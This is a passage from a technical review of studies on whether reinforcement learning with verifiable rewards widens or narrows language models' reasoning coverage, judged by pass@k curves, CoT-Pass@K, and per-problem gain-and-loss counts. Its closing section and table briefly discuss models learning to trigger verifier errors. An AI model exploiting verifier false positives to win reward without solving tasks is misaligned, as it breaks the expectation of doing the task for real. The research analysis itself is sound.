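| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +0.076 | −0.020 | 12 | 33 | Supported |
| ProRL-1.5B | +0.114 | −0.021 | 11 | 33 | Supported |
| AceReason-7B | +0.053 | +0.008 | 22 | 14 | None |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +0.037 | −0.001 | 21 | 22 | Visible at k = 15, unsupported |

Two 1.5B models lost coverage, but the evidence doesn't support a loss in two 7B models. Model size could explain the difference, but the models also differ in training data and recipe. AceReason's small lead at k = 128 isn't evidence of wider coverage, since a split of 22 to 14 could easily arise by chance. Base models therefore overtake some RLVR models, but the supported losses are about 2 points.

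### Lucky answers and CoT-Pass@K

Lucky guesses can raise pass@k even when a model guesses occasionally. On AIME, a model that guesses at random in one of every ten responses would solve about 10% of the problems by luck at k = 1,024 and 56% at k = 8,192. If the base model guesses more often than the trained model, luck alone could produce a crossover.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems, those with accuracy above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because a model could occasionally answer them without writing any reasoning. After they set aside one ambiguous case, the base model had a valid solution for five of six hard problems, and the trained model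 for four of six.

Whether a solution counts as correct reasoning depends on how strict the reader is. The study prints two AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning by the base model. One is for a problem about residents who own rings, golf clubs, spades and candy hearts. The model adds the four totals and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

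In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning before the answer. It uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts a response as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. In one example, the base model reached the correct answer, 480, despite wrongly assuming that a rhombus was a square, so the response counts as correct under pass@k but not under CoT-Pass@K.

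Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in Yue and colleagues' study. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which postdates the base model's training data. The effect was much weaker on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model already found valid solutions within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on MinervaMath. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's physics questions and free-form answers, since DAPO-Qwen-32B was trained on mathematics problems with integer answers.

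An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning. It checked each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority, or all three. Their evidence that the judge is reliable is a set of hand-checked cases from difficult problems, with no measured error rate. They note that for each difficult case, at least one of the three rules gave the correct classification. This is weak support, because when the checks disagree, the "at least one" rule accepts the solution and the "all three" rule rejects it, so one of them has to be right.

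Repeating the check helps only if the judge's errors vary between attempts. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer to a problem through flawed reasoning in 30 of 1,024 samples, and the judge accepts each flawed solution with probability 0.05. If the judge's errors are independent, requiring each solution to pass three checks leaves a 0.4% chance that at least one of the 30 is accepted. If the judge instead gives the same verdict every time it checks a given solution, the chance is 79%.

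Such false positives would mostly help the base model, since Wen and colleagues report that it writes more flawed solutions, and would make the measured gap too small. Wrong rejections are the greater concern. The judge's instructions list missing steps as an error, so a base model that writes shorter solutions could fail even when its method is valid. A fair test would have people grade a random sample of solutions from both models, without knowing which model wrote each one, and measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

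Luck probably doesn't explain the crossovers that Yue and colleagues saw in programming, but the evidence from programming is mixed. Yang found no supported crossover for DeepScaleR or ProRL on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ with an 8k-token limit. According to Wen and colleagues, AceReason's developers reported that it kept its lead over the base model at large k on a newer version of LiveCodeBench. On AIME, CoT-Pass@K weakens the case against new abilities, but its evidence comes from one model pair and 60 problems.

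### Whether the base model already has the trained model's solutions

Two models can have the same pass@k while solving different problems, so Yue and colleagues also listed the problems that each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems and its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In the part of the LiveCodeBench results that they printed, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. This fits the claim that training adds almost nothing, but the numbers are small. On AIME, only the base model solved problems that the other missed, and its lead of four has a two-sided p-value of 0.125.

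They then tested whether the base model would be likely to write the trained model's solutions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a response of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token | problem and earlier tokens))

and a lower value means that the model finds the text more predictable. For two randomly chosen AIME problems, they drew 16 responses from each model and calculated their perplexity under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they looked like text that the base model tends to write.

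The test covered only two problems, and it did not focus on problems that only the trained model solves. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a single unlikely step. Suppose the base model gives 999 tokens of a solution a probability of 0.9 each, and one decisive token a probability of 0.0001. The base model would take that step only once in 10,000 attempts, but the solution's perplexity is 1.12, compared with 1.11 if the decisive token also had a probability of 0.9. If RLVR made the step common, this test could not detect the gain.

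Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a higher pass@k than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k measured, so pass@k can detect wider coverage. This result doesn't show that reinforcement learning cannot widen coverage, because the distilled model had a stronger model's solutions to learn from.

Yang's GRPO and supervised fine-tuned models allow a closer comparison because they share a base model and a pool of 8,000 training problems. At k = 4,096, the supervised fine-tuned model solved a net 24 more of the 3,000 test problems than the base model, and the four GRPO models each solved 10 to 17 fewer. The confidence bands for the GRPO differences all included zero.

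*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest sample counts, between 1,024 and 16,384 per problem. It defines a model's empirical support as the correct answers the model produces with probability above a small threshold, so that sampling would realistically find them. Training preserves an answer if it is in both models' support, expands the support if the answer is only in the trained model's, and shrinks the support if the answer is only in the base model's. Correct responses to a problem that give the same answer count as one, so the numbers of answers preserved, gained and lost are in effect numbers of problems.

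| Trained model | Both (preserved) | Trained only (expanded) | Base only (shrunk) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

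Every model lost more problems than it gained. For ProRL and Skywork, the imbalance is far too large to be due to chance. For Phi-4 and OLMo, an imbalance at least as large would occur more than 10% of the time if each changed problem were equally likely to be a gain or a loss.

The gains and losses both include some noise. If two identical models each solve a problem once in n attempts on average, then with n samples from each, there is a 23% chance that only the first solves it and the same chance that only the second does. So the 48 problems in ProRL's second row may not all reflect new abilities, and some of its 175 losses would disappear on resampling. With sample budgets this large, models can also get answers right by guessing. On AIME 2024, the base model's pass@8,192 was 93.3% and ProRL's was 83.3%, a difference of three problems that guessing could easily explain.

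Even with these uncertainties, the table supports a weaker conclusion than Yue and colleagues' own. RLVR mostly leaves the set of reachable problems unchanged and tends to remove more problems than it adds. The gains are rare, but there are too many to claim that RLVR adds none, particularly for OLMo, where they make up about 10% of the problems the trained model solved.

### Whether longer training changes the result

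In reply to Yue and colleagues, ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single domain and stopped before real exploration began, according to Wen and colleagues. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trains a 1.5B model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. It uses GRPO with several changes intended to keep outputs varied, such as periodically replacing the reference copy that the penalty term compares the model with. Its developers reported new reasoning patterns but, by Wen and colleagues' account, also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

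*The Invisible Leash?* tests this reply directly, and four of its authors also worked on ProRL. Wu, Xuan and colleagues included puzzles that ProRL's developers had singled out as difficult for the base model. They found that the trained model reached solutions the base model did not on some of these puzzles, such as colouring a graph with 20 vertices, but that the base model had wider coverage on others, such as counting animals' legs or working out family relationships. ProRL's second version gained 48 problems, 39 of them outside mathematics, and lost 175, of which 113 were outside mathematics.

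The first and second versions both have a net loss of 127 problems, because the second has 12 more gains and 12 more losses than the first. Yang's supported crossover for ProRL on competition problems also suggests a loss. Long and varied training can therefore produce gains on particular tasks, but in these results it doesn't prevent losses elsewhere. In Yue and colleagues' run, which used only mathematics problems, more training increased the loss.

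Evidence on training length is still limited because no study has varied it alone. ProRL also used different tasks and a different algorithm from the shorter runs. Yang's controlled runs kept the base model and the pool of problems fixed, but they used only about 100 updates, 17 to 30 times fewer than DeepScaleR or ProRL.

### Tasks built from known skills

Competition benchmarks mix many skills, and nobody knows exactly which ones a base model learned in pretraining. In controlled tasks, researchers choose the component skills and test the model on combinations that never appeared in training.

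*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The study represented each solution as a tree showing which calculations feed into others. For example, (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) is a balanced tree because it joins two separate calculations, while 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)) is a deeper, unbalanced one. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than in training and used tree shapes they had not seen. They learned shallow balanced trees first and continued to struggle with trees that had most of their calculations on the right-hand side. A single pass@k average can't show which structures a model has learned.

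*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a programming study, reports a larger change. Its tasks include writing programs that simulate moving objects, with features such as a rotating box, a moving box or gravity. Training rewarded a program only if it passed every test. On feature combinations absent from training, the full-pass rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. It stayed near zero on motions that needed a different kind of solution, such as perfectly periodic paths.

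This is strong evidence that training transferred to new combinations, but "near zero" does not rule out rare successes. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have a pass@1,024 of 0.64. Showing that the base model could not practically solve these combinations would require hundreds or thousands of samples from it per task.

Gains on long tasks can also come from doing each step more reliably. If a task has 50 steps and the base model gets each right with probability 0.8, it completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.004. If training raises the success rate per step to 0.95, the model completes the task in 7.7% of attempts, and its pass@256 is nearly 1. At k = 256 the task looks newly solvable, although the base model could already do every step. Whether this is a new ability or greater reliability is partly a matter of definition, and an evaluation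 should report success rates for both individual steps and the whole task.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on separate steps with training on whole sequences of steps. In one task, the model edits a list. For example, it may have to start with [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single edits was not enough to teach the model to combine them. Training on sequences substantially improved performance on sequences and largely preserved or improved performance on single edits. A model therefore seems to have to learn to carry intermediate results forward, in addition to learning the edits.

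The model still needs the component skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations after supervised training had taught the model the individual skills. A Llama-3.2-1B model trained this way reached 36.93% on the study's zero-shot test. Supervised training directly on combined tasks did better on tests closer to its training data but generalised less well to the zero-shot ones.

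These experiments show that RLVR can extend a model to combinations it did not train on, which contradicts a general claim of "no new ability". They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary mathematics runs, where the training problems may require few new combinations or the base model may already be capable of most of them.

### What a curve at large k supports

A flat curve means that average coverage changed little, but the two models may still solve different problems. At k = 128, Skywork's coverage was 0.001 lower than its base model's, yet it solved 21 problems that the base model missed and missed 22 that the base model solved. To find out whether Skywork gained an ability, the evaluator has to draw new samples on those 21 problems and read the solutions.

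If the trained model's lead over the base model persists or widens at large k, the trained model finds correct answers to more of the problems within k attempts. Before concluding that training added a new ability, the evaluator should check the response limit, look for contamination and verify that the reasoning is valid.

A falling curve, with the trained model behind the base model at large k, means that the trained model solves fewer problems overall within the sampling budget. It may still solve some problems that the base model did not, as ProRL did, and it may still solve the lost ones at a lower rate. The curve does not explain why training made particular problems harder to solve.

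All three readings depend on the number of samples, because a model that fails a problem n times may still be able to solve it. If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.023 |
| 256 | 0.012 |
| 1,024 | 0.0029 |
| 4,096 | 0.0007 |

Yang found that some problems looked unsolvable only because the model was sampled too few times. At the 16k-token limit, ProRL failed all 256 attempts at each of 22 problems that its base model had solved. With 4,352 attempts per problem, some of them at top-p = 1, it solved nine of the 22 at least once. It never solved the other 13, but its success rate on each could still be as high as 0.0007.

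A claim about a new ability is therefore more precise when it gives both models' success rates. Suppose that, on a new set of samples, the base model fails all 4,096 attempts at a problem and the trained model succeeds in 30% of its attempts. The base model's success rate is then probably below 0.07%, which would mean training raised the rate at least 400-fold.

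## How training moves probability between answers and between problems

RLVR can make a model stop solving problems that its base model solved, even when the verifier never rewards a wrong answer. An idealised version of RLVR does not cause these losses, so they probably result from how real training differs from it.

### The idealised solution

Many RLVR objectives subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training could maximise the expected reward minus this penalty exactly for every problem, the result would be the base model's distribution reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

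trained probability of a response ∝ base probability × exp(reward / λ)

With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/λ), leaves the wrong ones alone, and rescales them all to add up to 1. If the success rate on a problem is p before training and q afterwards, then

q / (1 − q) = e^(1/λ) × p / (1 − p)

With λ = 1/3, the odds of success rise by a factor of about 20. A success rate of 0.5 becomes 0.95, 0.01 becomes 0.17, and 0.0001 becomes 0.002. The success rate rises on every problem the base model can solve at all, so pass@k rises at every k. The relative frequencies of different correct solutions to a problem don't change.

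*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) concludes that losses at large k must come from training on a limited number of samples, because the exact solution has no such losses. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that no problem's success rate would fall if each problem had its own parameters and training followed the exact gradient. Real models share parameters across problems, so an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another.

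Real runs also stop far short of the idealised solution. Three of Yang's GRPO runs used λ = 0.001, which at that solution would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^1000 and make the model solve practically every problem it had ever solved. The effect on hard problems therefore depends more on the path training takes than on the idealised solution.

### Missing signal on hard problems

If a model solves a problem with probability 0.01, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer with probability 0.99^8, or 0.92. The table shows this probability for other success rates.

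| Success rate | pass@256 | Groups of 8 with no correct rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 98.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 92.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 66.3% |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 43.0% |

A group with only wrong answers gives GRPO no learning signal, so it neither reinforces those answers nor helps the rare correct one. Updates from other problems still change the model. If they make the correct answer less likely, later groups will contain it even less often, and the all-wrong groups will not raise its probability again.

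Repeated passes through the data help only partly. Twenty passes with groups of eight give 160 rollouts per problem. If the success rate stays at 0.01, there is a 20% chance that none of the 160 is correct. If updates from other problems cut the rate to 0.001 early on, that chance is 85%. When a correct rollout does appear, the GRPO update is strong: one correct rollout in eight gives an update multiplier of 0.33, compared with a maximum of 0.5. Whether the model learns to solve a hard training problem may therefore depend on whether a correct rollout appears early enough.

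This argument applies directly only to training problems. Training can worsen performance on held-out problems only through shared parameters. This might happen because the methods those problems need also rarely succeeded in training, and so were seldom reinforced.

Zhou's experimental evidence for this account is hard to rely on. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO using three seeds, and reports that the losses were concentrated in problems with a base success rate below 0.10 but a pass@256 above 0.4. The paper gives an average of 654 lost problems in that group but only 201 among all problems, which is impossible if both counts come from the same set. The average scores are also identical to those Yue and colleagues published for step 150 of their run (25.1% at k = 1 and 68.3% at k = 256), although Zhou trained for 1,000 steps. The calculation about all-wrong groups doesn't depend on these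 results.

### Updates on problems already solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues look instead at the problems that do produce updates. A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. At k = 256, this multiplier is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 0.01, and almost zero when p is 1/8. Once a model gets one rollout in eight right, more training on that problem can therefore improve pass@1 a lot but can hardly improve pass@256. The updates still change the model's behaviour on other problems. They count these updates as overtraining too, and argue that, judged by pass@256, most RLVR updates are overtraining from the first pass onward.

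One success in eight is weak evidence that a problem is safely solved, because a problem with a success rate of 0.002 will occasionally have one too. But the imbalance grows during training. In their run of 20 passes, the share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

That run's final scores match those they list for REINFORCE. This matters because their version of REINFORCE keeps updating on groups where every rollout is correct, while GRPO gets no signal from those groups. Continued training on fully solved groups therefore can't explain the losses they found with GRPO, although GRPO still updates on groups with one to seven correct rollouts.

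They also tested the explanation by training separate models only on groups with exactly zero, one, four or eight correct rollouts. Training only on all-wrong groups raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on groups with more correct rollouts tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number correct. In this experiment a wrong rollout had a reward of −1 rather than 0, so an all-wrong group made the sampled wrong answers less likely, whereas GRPO would have learned nothing from it.

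The result supports both accounts, because it suggests that hard problems benefit from a signal and that coverage suffers when the signal comes only from easier ones. But it rests on one run per setting with one 7B model. The all-wrong groups also include many problems the model can already solve with enough attempts. A problem with a pass@256 of 0.99 produces an all-wrong group 87% of the time.

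### Whether all hard problems get harder

Neither account predicts which hard problems a model will lose. The simplest assumption is uniform sharpening, in which a problem's success rate after training depends only on its success rate before. Researchers often write this in log-odds, meaning log(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds after = β × log-odds before + γ

In the idealised solution, β = 1 and γ = 1/λ, so the success rate rises on every problem. If β is greater than 1, success rates below a break-even point fall. With β = 2 and γ = 4, the break-even rate is 0.018, so a success rate of 0.1 rises to 0.40, while one of 0.005 falls to 0.0014. Averaged over these two problems, the pass@k curves from before and after training cross.

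Yang's results from September 2026 contradict this account. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL-1.5B solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. ProRL solved the first problem 53 times in one half of its attempts and 52 times in the other half, so chance in sampling ProRL doesn't explain the difference between the two problems.

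Two problems with 14 successes in 128 could still have somewhat different true success rates, and a very steep curve could turn a small difference into a large one. Yang calculated that this explanation would require a slope of at least 5.9 for ProRL, but the steepest slope in the fitted curve was 2.8. The required slope also kept growing as Yang used more base samples to estimate each success rate, as expected if problems with the same success rate respond differently. Yang's tests rejected a single curve in all 20 comparisons, which included programming problems and two base models from outside the Qwen family.

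This variation lowers pass@k even when average pass@1 does not change. Suppose two problems both have a success rate of 0.02 after training. Their average pass@128 is 0.92. If one instead has a rate of 0.04 and the other has a rate of zero, the average pass@1 is still 0.02, but the average pass@128 is only 0.50.

Yang's estimate of what training does to a typical hard problem also changes when the model allows problems with equal base success to differ. β falls from 1.24 in the single-curve fit to 0.96 for DeepScaleR-1.5B, and from 1.81 to 0.84 for ProRL. So hard problems gained, on average, at least as much in log-odds as easier ones, and a few severe losses had looked like a general decline in the single-curve fit. Yang then replaced the spread of outcomes at each base success rate with its average. This removed ProRL's crossover but only moved DeepScaleR's from k = 23 to k = 51. Uneven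 losses therefore explain only part of DeepScaleR's crossover in this analysis, and some general decline among the hardest problems may explain the rest.

Yang suggests that equally hard problems respond so differently because the base model's wrong answers are distributed differently. Suppose the correct answer starts with probability 0.1, and training squares the probability of every answer, multiplies the correct one by 5, and rescales. The correct answer rises to 0.85 if the other 0.9 is spread evenly over ninety wrong answers, but falls to 0.06 if a single wrong answer has all of it. This is a simplified model of sharpening and not a derivation from GRPO, which has no step that squares probabilities. It predicts that the problems a model gets worse at should tend to have one dominant wrong answer.

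### Problems lost to a repeated wrong answer

In each of Yang's comparisons, one with DeepScaleR and one with ProRL, 33 of the 1,060 competition problems (3.1%) were solved only by the base model. In the controlled GRPO runs for which Yang gives this share, it was about 2%.

Some of these losses are probably noise. The base model solved 27 of the 1,060 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR failed all 128 of its attempts on 59% of those 27 problems, and ProRL did on 44%. But if a problem's true success rate stayed at 1 in 128, a second set of 128 attempts would contain no successes 37% of the time, so ProRL's losses in this group are only slightly more common than resampling would produce. The gains are much clearer. On the problems in this group that each trained model did solve, its median success rate was seven times the base model's. Without any change, it would have been about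 the same.

To test whether the lost problems caused the crossovers, Yang removed them and recalculated the curves. At k = 128, the difference from the base model changed from −0.020 to +0.012 for DeepScaleR and from −0.021 to +0.011 for ProRL. Removing every lost problem was bound to eliminate the negative difference, because with 128 samples per problem, the difference at k = 128 depends only on how many problems were gained and lost.

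A more useful comparison removed the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, chosen without considering the trained model's results. Both crossovers remained, which suggests that they depend on those particular losses and not just on the presence of hard problems. But the same comparison removed the visible crossovers for Skywork-OR1-7B and for the GRPO run with groups of 16, so it can't support that conclusion for those models.

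The responses provide better evidence. More than 99% of the trained models' responses to lost problems finished normally with a boxed answer, and Yang found no correct answers that the verifier had rejected. The most common wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of responses in the two 32k-token comparisons and 88% in ProRL's 16k-token comparison. On similarly hard problems that the models had not lost, it accounted for 32%. In half the cases, the trained model's most common wrong answer was also the base model's, as expected from the example with one dominant wrong answer.

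The correct answer to one problem is 179/250, but a trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 responses. In the reasoning Yang quotes, the model finds the overlap between regions that the correct solution must account for. It then expresses doubt about this step and returns to the simpler calculation that ignores the overlap.

Yang also tested whether ProRL could solve lost problems when it continued from the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. The test used nine problems that ProRL kept failing, where the base model had produced a complete correct solution in a new set of samples.

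| Correct tokens supplied | Successful continuations |
|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 | 0% |
| 512 | 0.7% |
| 2,048 | 2.3% |
| 4,096 | 17.2% |

Even when given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, which was usually nearly all of it, ProRL never reached the correct answer on five problems. This suggests that ProRL not only starts badly but also departs from a correct approach later on. Measuring how much of this is due to training would require having the base model continue from the same openings. The base model rarely solved these problems either, and it might also fail to finish many of the solutions.

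### GRPO and supervised fine-tuning from one base model

Public RLVR models differ in training data, length of training and base model. Yang's five controlled runs all started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO, three of them with groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts, and the fourth with groups of 4 and a KL penalty ten times weaker. The fifth run was supervised and made 132 updates, using the 1,405 of the 8,000 training problems that had reference solutions.

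The table shows the results on 3,000 new problems. The interval for the first losing k comes from the simultaneous band, and the p-value comes from the one-sided test for a loss at any k up to 4,096.

| Run | First k behind in the estimate | Interval for first losing k | p-value | Net problems gained or lost at k = 4,096 | Certified crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | 103 or higher | 0.043 | −10 | No |
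| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | 95 to 791 | 0.008 | −17 | Yes |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | 114 or higher | 0.045 | −16 | No |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker penalty | 216 | 103 or higher | 0.075 | −14 | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | Above 4,096 | 1.00 | +24 | No |

All four GRPO estimates fell below zero near k = 200 and stayed there, but the band shows a crossover only for groups of 8. The runs with groups of 4 and 16 pass the one-sided test at the 0.05 level, but not after correction for testing four runs. Every GRPO band includes zero at k = 4,096, so the bands don't show that any of these models is still behind at that point. They do show the supervised model ahead at every k.

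The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training algorithm. The supervised model learned from written solutions, which could include methods the base model rarely used, while the GRPO models learned only from their own attempts. The supervised model's reliability also improved less, with pass@1 rising by 0.12, compared with 0.23 in the GRPO run with groups of 8.

These runs also provide a rough test of the missing-signal account. For a problem with a success rate of 0.01, a group of 16 contains a correct rollout 15% of the time, compared with 4% for a group of 4. If missing signal were the main cause of the losses, larger groups should have reduced them. The run with groups of 16 lost a net 16 problems, and the run with groups of 4 lost 10. The results show no sign that larger groups help, although the bands are too wide to rule out a benefit.

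### The no-free-lunch theorem

In October 2026, Liu argued that some loss is unavoidable whenever RLVR raises pass@1. The argument treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies. On every attempt, the model picks strategy j with probability w_j, and this strategy solves problem x with a fixed probability q_xj. The success rate on problem x is therefore

p_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj

Training changes only the weights w_j. In the idealised case, it again reweights exponentially, multiplying each w_j by exp(τ f_j) and rescaling, where τ grows with training. The reward f_j is now strategy j's average success over all problems, so a strategy that is essential for one problem can lose weight because it fails on most others.

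The main theorem assumes exclusive specialisation, meaning that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. The weights add up to 1, so raising one strategy's weight lowers the weight of at least one other, which reduces the success rate on the problems that only that other strategy can solve. Any change in the weights that raises pass@1 therefore lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

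Suppose strategy A always solves problems 1 and 2 but never problem 3, and strategy B always solves problem 3 but never the other two. If training raises the probability of choosing A from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers that of B from 0.4 to 0.1, average pass@1 rises from 0.53 to 0.63. Average pass@4 falls from 0.94 to 0.78 because the model now rarely uses the only strategy that solves problem 3.

Being the best strategy for some problem is not enough for the theorem to hold. Liu gives a counterexample in which three strategies are each the best on one of three problems:

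| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Moving weight to strategy 3, 60% of it from strategy 1 and 40% from strategy 2, leaves success on problem 1 unchanged and raises it on problems 2 and 3. A shift that helps some problems without hurting any is impossible exactly when the problems can be given positive weights that make every strategy's weighted total success equal. Liu also shows that near-exclusive specialisation rules out such shifts if the other strategies' success on each specialist's problems is low enough.

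A loss on one problem doesn't necessarily make the pass@k curves cross. To guarantee a crossover, Liu also assumes that every strategy that can solve the base model's hardest problem has an average success rate below the base model's pass@1. Training then reduces the weight of all those strategies, so the lowest success rate falls further and the base model leads once k is large enough. If a generally successful strategy can also solve the hardest problem, the curves may never cross.

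The proof of the main theorem is sound, but its assumptions exclude several ways RLVR could help. The theorem assumes that each strategy's success rate is fixed, so training can't make the model carry out a method more accurately. If training reduced arithmetic errors in both strategies A and B, all three problems in the example could improve. Because the setup assumes that training adds no skill, the theorem can't establish Liu's broader claim that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve.

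The model also uses the same strategy weights for every problem. A language model reads the problem first, so it could learn to use A on problems 1 and 2 and B on problem 3. Liu shows that losses disappear when each problem has separate parameters, because training can then adjust the model's behavior on each problem independently. The theorem doesn't show where real models fall between these two extremes.

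Liu did not train a language model, and the empirical support comes from applying the theory to Zhou's published scores, which have the problems already described. The main prediction is also hard to test, because almost any run will make some problem at least slightly harder. The prediction of a crossover is more informative. Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave most weight to rarely solved problems in one modified run, and the trained model matched or beat the base model at every reported k up to 256 on four benchmarks. This is only one run, and a crossover could still occur beyond 256, but the result does not support the idea that every gain in pass@1 comes with a visible loss at larger k.

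### Checking individual problems

Pass@k curves can't distinguish uniform sharpening from uneven losses, because they depend only on the success rates in each model, not on which problem has which rate. Suppose two problems start with success rates of 0.1 and 0.01. If training changes these to 0.5 and 0.0001, the easier problem has improved and the harder one has declined. If it changes them to 0.0001 and 0.5, the opposite has happened, but the average pass@k curve is the same. Evaluators therefore need to keep the number of correct samples for each problem and each model.

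The most direct check is to plot each problem's success rate after training against its rate before. A wide vertical spread suggests that training affected equally hard problems differently. To rule out noise, the evaluator can split each model's samples in half and see whether the same problems stand out in both halves. An evaluator who groups problems by base success should use half of the base samples to define the groups and the other half to estimate the base success rates, for the same reason that a set of hard problems needs new samples.

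Lists of gained and lost problems need a similar check. Suppose two models each attempt a problem 256 times, and the first solves it c times while the second never does. If their true success rates were equal, the probability that all c successes would come from the first model is C(256, c) / C(512, c). Chen, Zheng and colleagues used this test on 976 held-out problems at the end of their 20-pass run.

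| Minimum number of correct samples, c | Probability of the split if nothing changed | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 38 | 152 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 17 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3 | 32 |

Most of the individual gains are weakly supported. Only three have at least five correct samples, compared with 32 of the losses. After the second pass, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but at the end of training it solved only 38. It solved 134 of them at one or more of the six checkpoints, but testing each problem six times also makes a lucky success more likely.

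The number of distinct final answers measures how far training has narrowed the model's responses. In Yang's controlled runs, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem in 256 attempts, the supervised model gave 8.6, and the GRPO models gave 4.0 to 4.4. The share of responses that gave the most common answer (the modal-answer share) rose from 51% to 69% with supervised fine-tuning and to 83–85% with GRPO.

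Neither the modal-answer share nor the number of distinct answers shows whether the narrowing was harmful. A higher modal-answer share makes the model more reliable on problems where its most common answer is correct, but leaves fewer attempts that could succeed where that answer is wrong. The evaluator should therefore report the share separately for these two groups of problems. The number of distinct answers also depends on the number of samples, so the evaluator should draw the same number from both models. This count misses cases where a model loses one of several methods that lead to the same answer.

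Entropy is easier to log during training, but it is a weaker measure of coverage. Training software usually reports token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the next token. In a simulation by Liu, token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27 while strategy entropy fell from 2.77 (the value for 16 equally likely strategies) to 2.14. This can happen when a model uses fewer strategies but words each one in more ways. Entropy calculated from final answers avoids that problem but doesn't measure correctness, so it can be the same whether 90% of responses give the right answer or 90% give the same wrong one.

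## Which verifier errors make reward and accuracy diverge

RLVR can make a model worse at some problems even when the verifier makes no mistakes. A faulty verifier can reduce accuracy much more, but the harm depends less on its overall error rate than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. A verifier can therefore make many mistakes and do little harm.

### Random and systematic errors

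*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* classifies verifier errors by what they depend on. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. For example, if a bug flips 20% of all rewards at random, the false-positive and false-negative rates both stay at 20% throughout training. A systematic error depends on something in the question or the response, such as a format, a keyword or the size of a numerical mistake, so its rate changes as the model learns to trigger or avoid it.

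| Error | Example | How the model can adapt | Usual effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A bug flips some rewards | It can't | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final value |
| Systematic false negative | Checker rejects correct answers in one format | Use another format and keep solving problems | Delay |
| Unexploitable false positive | Tests for one task miss a particular bug | Hardly at all | Little change or a gradual loss |
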